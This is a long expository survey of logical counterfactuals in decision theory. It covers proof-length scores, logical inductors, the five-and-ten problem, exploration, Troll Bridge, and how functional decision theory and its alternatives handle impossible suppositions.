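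One unfinished proposal is meant to copy Pearl's operation more directly. It treats sentences as points in a network and inferences as the links between them, so that a proof is a path from a trivial truth to the sentence it proves. Changing only that sentence would not help, since a reasoner could prove its double negation by the same route and recover it. The proposal is therefore to choose a set of sentences that every proof of the original one passes through, cut the links into this set from the rest of mathematics, make some of its sentences false, and work out what follows. It has no rule for choosing the set for a given supposition, and that choice determines which parts of arithmetic change.

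### Dependence on available lemmas

Proof lengths also depend on what a reasoner has already proved. Mathematicians build on useful theorems instead of deriving everything from the axioms of PA each time, and a reader of LaVictoire's proposal pointed out that this practice conflicts with the score. Adding a theorem to a theory's axioms does not change what the theory can prove, but it may greatly shorten some proofs.

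In Eisenstat's first example, the correct answer, U() = 10, scores higher because the proof of U() = 0 has to establish Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest proof of U() = 10 has 5 lines and its shortest refutation has 10,000. The score of U() = 10 is then 10,000/10,005, or more than 0.999. If we add Gödel's theorem to the theory as an axiom, the refutation may take only 15 lines, and the score falls to 15/20 = 0.75. What action 1 would achieve has not changed, because the programs are the same and the new axiom is already a theorem of PA.

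In 2011, Slepnev had pointed out the same weakness in another test based on proof length. Avoiding it would require naming a preferred system and justifying the choice, which neither Garrabrant nor LaVictoire claimed to have done.

The same reader suggested measuring distance by how long a particular search procedure takes to find a proof. This would explain the case of naive set theory, since human mathematicians were slow to find the contradiction. But the distance would vary between reasoners. Omega and the agent could disagree about what the agent would have done if a digit of pi were different, and the agent's reward would depend on how Omega searches for proofs, much as Dai had argued in 2009.

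## Assigning probabilities under an impossible hypothesis

An agent that does not yet know what it will do could treat A() = a as an uncertain event, like rain tomorrow, and calculate its expected utility conditional on that event. It would not need to compare proofs, but it would need to assign each action a probability above zero.

Mathematicians seem to reason like this about open conjectures. In 1993, someone who asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have been told that some elliptic curves are not modular. Because the theorem was proved in 1994, classical logic now also allows the answer that 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives this example and describes the first answer as more reasonable. It also presents a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences that has many of the properties people had asked for, which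 makes the method a good test of whether ordinary conditioning can replace logical counterfactuals.

### A market in logical sentences

The method gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 and revises the prices daily. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover slowly extends a list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

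Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader can find a mistake in the prices without knowing which sentences are true. For example, if φ costs less than "not not φ", it can profit by buying the first and selling the second, whatever φ means.

Many shares have no settled value yet, so the definition of exploitation uses the value of a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on a given day if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes every sentence on the prover's list true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

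Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most about 50t cents. After that, it gains 50 cents on every share it buys, so it exploits the market.

**Logical induction criterion.** A market is a logical inductor if no trader that works out its daily orders in polynomial time can exploit it.

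Polynomial time means that the calculation on day n takes no longer than some fixed power of n. An old argument for the laws of probability is that nobody should hold beliefs that a bookmaker could turn into a sure loss. The criterion weakens this requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power.

It is not obvious that any market meets the criterion, because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader allowed to buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Roughly, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues merges more traders into a single trader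 each day and looks for prices at which the merged trader makes no trades.

The probabilities that a logical inductor assigns converge, and their limits obey the laws of probability. Long before they converge, they reflect patterns that no proof has confirmed. For example, if distant digits of pi are hard to predict, the probability assigned to "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows.

### The price of an action the agent avoids

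The ability to learn patterns creates a difficulty for an agent that conditions on its own actions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of refutable sentences that a program can write down quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to zero, however long its refutation is. Suppose an agent makes a decision every day, and A_n is its program on day n. If the agent always cooperates from some day onward, the sentences "A_n = D" from that day on form such a sequence. The market soon prices each of them near zero, perhaps long before anyone could run A_n to check.

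Conditioning on such a sentence means dividing by its price. Suppose, for illustration, that "A_n = D" costs 0.1 cents and "A_n = D and U_n = 1" costs 0.09 cents. The probability that defecting yields 1 is then 0.9. If a trader pushes the second price down to 0.01 cents, the probability falls to 0.1, so a change of 0.08 cents reverses the agent's view of what defecting would achieve.

A theorem in the paper shows that conditioning a logical inductor on ψ gives prices that form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ as an extra axiom. But when the theory refutes ψ, this guarantees nothing about the prices, because any prices meet the criterion. The prover's list eventually contains enough to rule out every world in which ψ is true, so no plausible worlds remain in which a trader's net worth could keep growing.

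Garrabrant and colleagues saw some reason for hope. Until ψ is refuted, the prices have to reflect the possibility that it is true, and if the refutation takes a long time, those prices are probably reasonable. But they had no theorem showing this, and they listed good answers to such questions among the problems their method leaves open.

### A trader that cannot lose

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how the market's prices can go badly wrong in the five-and-ten problem. The agent's utility is its action divided by 10, so taking five yields 0.5 and taking ten yields 1. Each day the agent takes five if the market gives five the higher expected utility, and otherwise takes ten.

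One would like to prove that the agent ends up taking ten. Garrabrant instead describes a logical inductor for which it takes five forever. One trader in this market starts with most of the money and deals in conditional contracts. A contract on U given that the agent takes ten pays according to U if the agent does take ten, and returns the purchase price if it does not. Every day goes the same way:

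1. The trader uses its wealth to hold the expected utility of five at about 0.5 and that of ten at about 0.
2. The agent compares the two figures and takes five.
3. The utility is 0.5, so the contracts on five were correctly priced and the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The contracts on ten are void, and the trader gets its money back.
5. It begins the next day as rich as before.

Another trader could notice that ten is badly underpriced, but its bets on ten would also be void, so it could not profit from being right. The rich trader's claim about ten is a new form of spurious counterfactual. It goes uncorrected because it keeps the agent from testing it.

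The argument assumes that the prover works out each day's action and utility before the next day. If it does not, the same trick still works on a subset of days. The argument shows only that some logical inductor fails, not that a typical one would. A reader who asked how representative the rich trader was was told that these markets' behavior is hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

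The five-and-ten problem itself has an easier fix, because PA quickly proves that taking ten yields 1. A commenter pointed out that the agent takes ten if the market assigns probability 1 to every proved sentence and always respects "and", "or" and "not". But Garrabrant's example represents harder problems, where the agent cannot prove in time what any action yields and has to generalize from experience, which it lacks for any action it never takes.

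### Taking every action occasionally

The agent could get that experience by trying each action now and then, which people who design learning programs call exploration. Garrabrant's version uses a small number ε:

- If the market gives an action a probability below ε, take that action.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility.

This is the chicken rule with "probability below ε" in place of "provably not". The market can no longer stay almost certain that the agent avoids ten, since that would make the agent take it. Contracts on ten therefore settle from time to time, and anyone who bet that ten yields 0 loses money. In the long run, the agent takes ten on all but about a fraction ε of days.

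One reader proposed a milder remedy, in which extra traders with enough money keep each action's probability above ε without the agent ever having to explore. This would not work, because the trader with the false prices still gets refunds whenever the agent avoids ten. That trader loses only if the agent sometimes takes ten.

An agent that explores by taking every available action 1% of the time will eventually do something disastrous if it faces many decisions. Its designers could shrink ε over time so that exploration makes up a vanishing share of all decisions, but even one terrible action may be too many.

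A deeper problem is that the agent can now take an action either for its expected utility or because the exploration rule selects it. The two cases can differ in how long the program runs and, more importantly, in how well others can predict the result. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent cannot predict which rounds the agent will use for exploration, so it cooperates in them as usual. Defecting in those rounds therefore gives the agent a higher payoff, and it learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict this and defects too, so both do badly.

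Garrabrant gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the market itself is the predictor. Apart from a scaling factor, the utility is the action, 5 or 10, plus 100 times the probability that the market gave to the agent's taking 5. With ε at 1%, the payoffs for an agent that has settled on one action are as follows:

| What the agent usually does | Utility when it takes 5 | Utility when it takes 10 |
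|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 on 99% of days | 104 | 109 |
| Takes 10 on 99% of days | 6 | 11 |

In both rows, taking 10 yields 5 more than taking 5. An agent that usually takes 5 learns this by exploring and gradually switches to 10. It ends up in the bottom row with about 11, although it could have had about 104 by keeping its original policy. Exploration measures the effect of an unforeseen departure from a policy, while UDT evaluates the effect of the policy itself.

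The same thing happens outside logic. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that learn the value of each action from rewards in problems like Newcomb's. They show that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which uses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Taking 5 on nearly every day is not ratifiable, because 10 is the better action in the top row of the table.

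### A fact the predictor does not know

A stronger predictor could predict which days the agent explores. Exploring with 5 would then bring the large reward, and the agent would learn to take 5. Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain even with this predictor. Let b be a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the agent knows and the predictor does not. The agent again gets 5 or 10 for its action. If b is 1, it also gets 100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking 5 when b is 0.

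This problem is a version of counterfactual mugging for an agent that learns from repeated trials. An agent that always takes 10 averages 10. An agent that takes 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1 gets 5 in the first case and 110 in the second, for an average of 57.5. But an agent that learns from repeated trials never learns to do this, because taking 10 is better in each case. When b is 0, the prediction does not affect its payoff, and when b is 1, nothing it does changes what it would have done if b had been 0.

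Garrabrant compares it to keeping a secret. In his card game, Alice likewise hides her low cards, even though she loses something by it, so that she can hide the high ones.

An agent with an ordinary prior could choose its policy before it looked at b. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, because it does not form its later prices by conditioning its earlier ones on what the prover has found. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to supply one with universal inductors, a variant whose prices always form a probability distribution over worlds. The agent had one part that produced logical facts and another that chose a policy for responding to them. According to the post, this made the agent updateless about which logical theory it was in, such as whether Con(PA) held, but not about the results of computations, such as a digit of pi.

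One could instead fix a prior that gives some weight to inconsistent possibilities and condition it on each new proof. An agent would have a reason to do this, since it can expect to lose utility if its later beliefs predictably differ from those that conditioning would give. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* warns that someone who chooses which true theorems to prove to such an agent can manipulate its probabilities, and that its beliefs may become less accurate as it learns more. The agent would not anticipate this, because it assigns negligible probability to seeing such a sequence of proofs.

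### What to hold fixed

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends conditioning with a betting argument. If an agent's expectations about what would happen under an action differ from its expectations conditional on the action, a bookmaker can take its money, so the post concludes that the two should be equal. It also regards Troll Bridge, a problem in which agents that condition on their actions do something silly, as a real concern. The betting argument is weakest for actions the agent doesn't take, where logical counterfactuals matter most, because a bet conditional on an action is settled only if the agent takes that action.

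Even where every probability is positive, a probability distribution may leave a counterfactual open. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails, and someone who has not seen it guesses heads. If the guess had been tails, the coin would still have landed tails, since a guess does not turn a coin over. Now define a third quantity, the XOR of the two, which records whether the guess and the coin differ. If the guess is equally likely to be heads or tails, there are four equally likely cases:

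| Guess | Coin | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Same |
| Heads | Tails | Different |
| Tails | Heads | Different |
| Tails | Tails | Same |

The actual case is in the second row. If we change the guess and hold the coin fixed, we get the fourth row, where the coin shows tails. If we change the guess and hold the XOR fixed, we get the third row, where the coin shows heads. The probabilities give no reason to prefer the first answer, because the guess is independent of both the coin and the XOR, and any two of the three quantities determine the third.

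Conditioning on a guess of tails gives each side of the coin a definite probability of one half. But that probability applies to tosses in general, and Omega's question in the mugging is about one particular digit.

A "thin" counterfactual is any rule that matches outcomes under one guess with outcomes under the other and keeps the probabilities right. There are usually several such rules, and a "thick" account picks out the right one, as Pearl's theory does when it has a causal model of the coin and the guess. A logical inductor supplies prices for combinations of sentences, but no causal model of them. A reader suggested ranking sentences by simplicity and holding the simpler one fixed. But one can just as well take the XOR of the coin and the guess as basic and define the coin as the XOR of that quantity and the guess, which makes the coin the more complicated of the two.

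In Newcomb's problem, the better action depends on what one holds fixed when considering a different action. If one holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes is always better by $1,000, as causal decision theorists say. But an agent facing an accurate predictor does better with one box if one instead holds fixed whether the action and the prediction match, as UDT says.

### Building impossible worlds at random

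Garrabrant also tried to construct the impossible world directly and give it its own probabilities. He started from the Demski prior, which builds theories from random sentences much as the 2013 distribution does. To suppose a sentence φ, which must not contradict itself, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with a theory whose only axiom is φ.
2. Draw a random sentence, with a sentence of ℓ bits having weight 2^−ℓ.
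3. Add the sentence if it is true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The probability of ψ given φ is the probability that the final theory implies ψ. When φ is false, the theory still includes true sentences, except those ruled out by φ and the sentences added earlier. Garrabrant hoped that sentences far from φ would keep their real truth values, and that probabilities would change gradually for sentences closer to it.

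The result is an ordinary probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. Each theory is complete because, for any sentence, the procedure eventually draws either it or its negation, whichever is true. The procedure adds the drawn sentence if it is consistent with the theory so far; otherwise, the theory already implies the drawn sentence's negation. No program can carry out step 3, since none can recognize every truth of arithmetic, so Garrabrant suggested replacing the truths with PA or with a complete theory drawn from some distribution that a program can approximate.

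Garrabrant expected the method to agree roughly with the idea that short proofs mark legitimate counterfactuals. If φ → ψ has a simple proof, the few axioms in that proof will probably arrive early, and the theory will then imply ψ. The method might also not depend on how proofs are written, because it doesn't use their lengths. He stressed that he had proved none of this and that his intuitions might be very wrong.

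There is reason to doubt them. Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of arithmetic with seven short axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, can prove the output of any program that halts. It therefore refutes "A() = D" if the agent cooperates, and "the digit is even" if the digit is odd. A consistent theory that contains either false sentence, even the one about a single digit, must exclude at least one of the seven axioms. Which one it excludes depends on the order in which they happen to arrive. The natural proof that mutual defection yields 1 may need the same axioms.

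The procedure can also accept spurious conditionals. If the agent cooperates, "A() = D → U() = 3" is true of the natural numbers, just like "A() = D → U() = 1", and is equally short. The procedure accepts whichever comes first unless the theory already settles the matter.

### Settling bets by the length of disproofs

Another approach keeps the market but gives it separate prices for each supposition, which avoids dividing one tiny price by another. In a scheme that Benson-Tilsen wrote up, the inductor takes a possible action as input. Its prices satisfy the usual criterion for the action the agent actually takes, but there is no similar guarantee for the other actions, and he expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

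Such a market has no way to settle bets about actions the agent does not take. Counterfactual induction, a variant of logical induction, settles them using the lengths of proofs. Its author thought it also came closer to how people reason. When asked how a shock to Estonia's lumber supply would affect pencil prices, people imagine the shock and work out its effects, rather than estimating the probability that the shock and a price change both occur and dividing by the probability of the shock.

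Let A now stand for a finite set of axioms, possibly inconsistent, such as some axioms of arithmetic together with "the agent takes ten". Write ℓ(A, φ) for the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A and φ. A natural first attempt at a probability for φ is to divide ℓ(A, φ) by the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A alone. A sentence then gets a low value if a short proof shows that it contradicts A. If A is consistent and refutes φ, the denominator is infinite, so the value is 0, as it should be.

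This first attempt fails for a sentence unrelated to A. Neither the sentence nor its negation shortens the path to a contradiction, so both have a value of 1, and together they have a value of 2. The final version places five conditions on V_A(φ), the value of φ when one supposes A:

1. V_A(φ) is at most ℓ(A, φ)/m(A), where m(A) is the smallest value of ℓ(A, ψ) for any ψ that follows from A by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone.
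2. If those rules and A show that two sentences are equivalent, the sentences have the same value.
3. V_A(φ) + V_A(¬φ) = 1.
4. V_A(A) = 1.
5. V_A(φ or ψ) is at most V_A(φ) + V_A(ψ).

The complicated denominator in condition 1 prevents a conflict with conditions 2 and 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ and ψ each lead to a contradiction in 200 characters, while the shortest contradiction from A alone takes 1,000, mostly to show that ψ is equivalent to ¬φ. If the denominator were 1,000, φ and ψ would each have a value of at most 0.2, but conditions 2 and 3 require their values to add up to 1. The sentence "φ or ψ" follows from A, and one can refute it in about 400 characters by refuting each half, so the denominator is at most 400 and each sentence may have a value of 0.5.

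If this works, the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem loses money by betting on U() = 0, even though the agent takes five. Suppose A includes the false axiom that the agent takes ten, m(A) is 10,000, and adding U() = 0 gives a contradiction in 50 characters, directly from the code of U(). The value of U() = 0 is then at most 0.005, so the trader's bet loses.

The values need not form a probability distribution. Suppose that exactly one of four events occurs, and that every set of one, two or three of them has a value of 1/2. Conditions 3 and 5 hold, since opposite sets add up to 1 and no union has a value greater than the sum of its parts' values. Any probability distribution gives the four statements of the form "one of these three events occurs" a total of 3, because each event belongs to three of the four sets. Here their values total only 2. If the market's prices formed a probability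 distribution, a trader could sell one share of each statement for a total of $3 and owe only $2. The market therefore has to use more general prices, under which "one of these events occurs" can cost less than the events cost separately. The author assumed that proof lengths could produce these values but did not give axioms that do so.

It is also unclear whether suitable values always exist. The author was fairly confident that they do whenever the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone derive no contradiction from A, but could prove only the first four conditions together. The author asked readers for counterexamples to condition 5, or for a way of counting proof length that would make it hold. Even if suitable values exist, a weaker statement can have a lower value than a stronger one that implies it, because the implication may take long to prove. The prices can avoid this oddity.

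The five conditions do not restrict which inferences a short proof may use. A proof can still reason backwards from an action to its mathematical causes, which is what made the score fail in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. A market could therefore satisfy all five conditions and still settle its bets in favor of the wrong answer.

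## Decision procedures that avoid inconsistent hypotheses

Proof-length scores, market prices and logical priors are all attempts to get a definite answer from a supposition that arithmetic refutes. Several writers think an agent should not make such suppositions. They argue partly from a later version of Eisenstat's first counterexample, in which an agent goes wrong without adding any false axiom.

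### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent can cross a river by wading, for a utility of 0, or by taking a bridge, for a utility of 10 if it holds. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the dumb reason is unsound logic, so the bridge explodes only if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. The bridge is therefore safe, assuming PA is sound.

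The agent looks for every provable conditional from an action to a utility and takes the action with the highest utility it finds. It wades, because PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. PA proves that wading yields 0, so the agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. PA then proves two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross. By explosion it also proves that crossing yields 10, and it can verify that the agent acts on that proof and crosses.
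4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it should be unsure. He does not object to its refusal to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own logic consistent, and so cannot prove the bridge safe.

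In a second version, this certainty is plainly a mistake. The agent now uses probabilities and assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to wading, it wades. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule, which is a form of the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so only the first rule could make it cross, and in that case the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore again proves that crossing yields −10.

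The agent refuses to cross however small the damage from an explosion would be. If an explosion had a utility of -0.000001 and a safe crossing had a utility of 10, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. This agent doesn't weigh the risk, because it has already proved that the bridge will explode if it crosses.

Experience does not solve the problem if the troll also counts random exploration as a dumb reason. According to Demski, who leaves out the proof, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the Löb argument and stops crossing.

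One reader thought the reasoning sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should not start by assuming that only a madman would make it and that the rest of the game will therefore go badly. The move might look mad only because the player avoids it. Another reader asked for a chess position where this could happen, and Demski did not claim that such cases are common. He was using the problem to test theories of counterfactuals, so a rare case was enough.

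Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as an argument for counterfactuals that can differ from what the agent can prove. Dropping the chicken rule instead would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common.

### Intervening on the action

Causal decision theory already has counterfactuals of this kind. The agent evaluates crossing by intervening on its action, as in Pearl's theory. The edited model is consistent because it no longer contains whatever determined the action. Crossing a bridge does not make PA inconsistent, so the agent crosses unless it already had serious doubts about PA.

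In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, this agent defects and gets 1. It also refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi, because paying changes neither the digit nor Omega's prediction.

The agent keeps its model consistent by leaving out part of what it knows. Chris Leong, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, describes the imagined agent as the kind that defects until the moment of decision, when it "magically" cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a problem adapted from Gibbard and Harper. Death, a perfect predictor, will come for the agent tomorrow in whichever city the agent chooses. The agent can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and it values survival at $1,000,000. It dies either way, so it should stay and save the $1,000. But an agent using causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed, so the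 more it expects to stay, the more it wants to flee. If it settles into near-even odds between the cities, it acts as if it had about an even chance of surviving, so it declines to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would actually give it that chance.

The causal agent imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake, which is as impossible as a program returning the wrong output. Choosing at random does not remove this difficulty. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a deterministic program that decides to toss a coin would make the same decision every time. It still has to work out what would follow from a decision it does not make.

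### Replacing the agent's code

An agent could instead edit the universe program. For each action a, it replaces every call to A() in U() with a short program that always returns a, then runs the result. The edited program is an ordinary program with one output, so no contradiction arises. In the five-and-ten problem, the two edited programs return 5 and 10, and spurious proofs about A() have no effect because the edited programs don't call A().

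If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma run the same code, the agent replaces both copies, compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. But its search for copies misses an opponent that does the same calculation in different code, a problem Nesov raised in 2010. The agent then treats the opponent's action as fixed, as a causal agent does, so both programs defect and get 1.

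The agent cannot fix this by replacing every program whose output matches its own. An opponent that cooperates unconditionally has the same output as a cooperating agent, but it would still cooperate if the agent defected. If the agent replaced that opponent too, it would overlook the payoff of 3 from defecting. The agent needs to know which programs depend on the same calculation as its own, which a theory of logical counterfactuals was supposed to determine.

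Replacement can also change what an opponent responds to. Suppose the opponent reads the agent's code and cooperates only with programs that cooperate because the opponent does. It defects against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects. The agent therefore calculates a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects, although a program that cooperated because the opponent did would have earned 2.

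For the logical coin, the edit does not change the part of U() that calculates pi. An agent that can run the edited program finds that the digit is even and that paying loses $100, so it refuses. An agent that cannot run it can treat the parity as uncertain and pay, provided its edit also applies to Omega's prediction.

### Conditionals without counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor's case against logical counterfactuals starts with a robot that knows its source code and takes action X. Later it simulates the code and confirms that the code returns X. The robot still feels that it could have taken Y. But a world where the same code returns Y on the same input is incoherent, and Taylor thinks that reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction.

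She offers two ways to do without it. One is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before acting, the robot does not know which action it will take, so it can use ordinary "if … then" statements about each option. Afterwards it knows that it took X, so every statement that begins "if I took Y" is trivially true.

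Slepnev's proof-searching agents already work this way, and they cooperate with identical programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the logical coin, an agent that has calculated the digit treats it as known and refuses to pay. Taylor acknowledges that such an agent is inconsistent over time in counterfactual mugging, since it would earlier have committed itself to paying.

Nonrealism also makes it hard to criticize anyone's choice. An observer who has worked out what the agent will do finds all the conditionals about its other options trivial, while the agent does not. The two can therefore disagree about whether the action was good without either being wrong by the nonrealist standard. Nonrealism does not avoid the Troll Bridge problem either. Taylor agrees that it probably needs something like the chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is a problem for such rules.

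### Source code that depends on the policy

Taylor came to prefer the view that an agent's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, its code would have been some other program, and it would have read that program instead. The robot went wrong by assuming that what it had already seen could not depend on what it did next. This view does not require a world where one program has two outputs.

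This view also keeps spurious proofs from misleading the agent. Such a proof shows that a particular program returns X, but an agent that supposes it takes Y also supposes that it is not running that program. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary. She is less sure about Troll Bridge, because many of the code changes an agent could imagine, such as adding a special exception, would count as "stupid" reasons that a troll could punish.

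In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's choice depends on why the two programs are identical. If someone copied one from the other, different code for the agent probably means different code for the opponent, so the agent cooperates. If two programmers happened to write the same code, the most likely world where the agent's code defects may be one where the opponent's code is unchanged, and the agent gets more utility by defecting in that world. For the logical coin, Taylor intends the agent to be updateless about observations but to accept what it learns about mathematics, so it refuses to pay once it has calculated the digit.

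One commenter worried that the worlds in which an agent has different code might be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and left has always given a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, it imagines being a program with a built-in exception, such as "go right on the tenth turn". The worlds that produce such odd programs may also be odd, and perhaps a tenth of them are far more rewarding than the real world. Among ten or so possible exceptions, one is likely to look better than going left, so the agent keeps going right when it should have learned not to. The commenter admitted that the argument was loose. Taylor replied that it is easier to imagine that a program which goes right is not a pure maximizer than that maximizing a utility which favors left leads to going right.

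### Erasing information

Leong likewise wants every alternative to be a consistent world. If the agent's full description allows only one action, he erases parts of the description until more than one action fits. He then looks for a function f′ that resembles the agent's real decision function f but gives the other output, and replaces f with f′ in every process linked to the agent's decision.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets that it maximizes utility and remembers only that it takes five with some probability p. Its expected utility is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes ten. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its choice.

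Erasing too much can leave the outcome undetermined. Suppose that taking one box in Newcomb's problem leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both boxes leads to a later choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten that it maximizes utility cannot predict what it would choose next. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all the choices, which makes it safe to forget.

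Identical programs cooperate under this method because f′ replaces f in both players. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, and argued that it gains nothing. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the real function, so to keep the prediction accurate, the agent must imagine that everything that predicts the real function behaves as if that function had changed. The agent again needs to know what depends on the function's output. Leong can answer that his edited model contains no contradiction, but he still has to say which processes are linked, and he takes this from a causal model in which someone has already identified the agent.

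Erasure is harder to apply to a digit of pi, because only one parity belongs to a consistent world, however much the agent forgets. Leong holds that if no erasure gives consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem. This rules out Nesov's version of the mugging but not Leong's own, in which Omega predicts how the agent would respond to being told a parity. In Leong's version, an agent that cannot check the digit pays.

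### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski credits Eisenstat with the idea of treating counterfactuals the way probability theory treats beliefs. People worked out the laws of probability without first settling which beliefs are correct. Similarly, an agent may have almost any beliefs about what its actions would achieve, as long as they meet a few conditions. One is that if the agent believes A would be true if B were, and B turns out to be true, then A must be true as well. Experience can therefore refute a counterfactual about an action the agent takes.

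Such an agent can cross the troll's bridge. Even if we suppose that PA proves that crossing is bad, the agent may still believe that it would get 10 by crossing, and cross for that reason. This is not a dumb reason, so the troll does not punish the agent. "Crossing is bad" therefore does not follow from "PA proves that crossing is bad", and Löb's theorem does not apply.

One could imagine a troll that punishes any agent whose counterfactual beliefs differ from its conditional ones. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide like an evidential agent, and evidential agents don't cross. No agent could then get the payoff of 10, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

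This freedom permits bad beliefs too. Demski considers Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box. Two sets of beliefs about the payoffs are:

| Belief | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The action does not affect the prediction | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| The prediction matches the action | 10 | 1 |

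Suppose the agent starts with the first belief, takes one box as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that the large box was full and that taking both boxes would have paid $11. Because it did not take both, nothing it observes can correct this conclusion, and it may go on believing forever that taking both is better.

Demski therefore wants the agent to learn counterfactual beliefs that agree with its conditional ones. Bets about an action would count only when the agent takes that action. The second belief would then win, because it is right about whichever action the agent takes. A similar agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy would learn to cooperate, whereas the permissive theory allows either verdict. But ordinary conditional bets respond to proofs, so the Löb argument would apply again. Demski needs bets that respond to experience but not to a proof that crossing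 is bad, and he has not constructed them. He also says that none of these proposals handles counterfactual mugging, so they give no reason to pay on a logical coin.

### The defense from functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, keeps the supposition that these proposals try to avoid. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function had a different output. Formally, it intervenes as in Pearl's theory, but on a variable that represents the function's output instead of the agent's physical act. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on this variable, so the agent cooperates.

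"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" first states the theory with an operator that changes an agent's beliefs to represent a scenario where some logical sentence is true. Because it is not clear how to define this operator, the paper then assumes that the agent is given a graph of everything that depends on the output of its decision function. It describes how to construct such graphs as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Omega would need a similar graph of what depends on a digit of pi.

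They nevertheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if it were false, although either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs less than a full theory, since it only has to ask how things such as predictions would change if its function had a different output, and people do this fairly well.

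The example of the mathematicians supports only a weaker claim. Nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, so a mathematician who supposes it false has no proof that contradicts the supposition. An agent that has just begun to deliberate is in the same position, and Taylor's conditionals also work in that case. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent that understands their theory to be almost certain that it will take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent must still evaluate taking both, so it is more like a mathematician who supposes the conjecture false while already having a proof of it.

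Mathematicians sometimes suppose things they believe to be false, usually to refute them. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), gives the example of supposing that there is a largest prime. Mathematicians accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and conclude that the supposition is false. Schwarz argues that if an agent supposed in this way that its output was different, anything would follow and functional decision theory would be "doomed".

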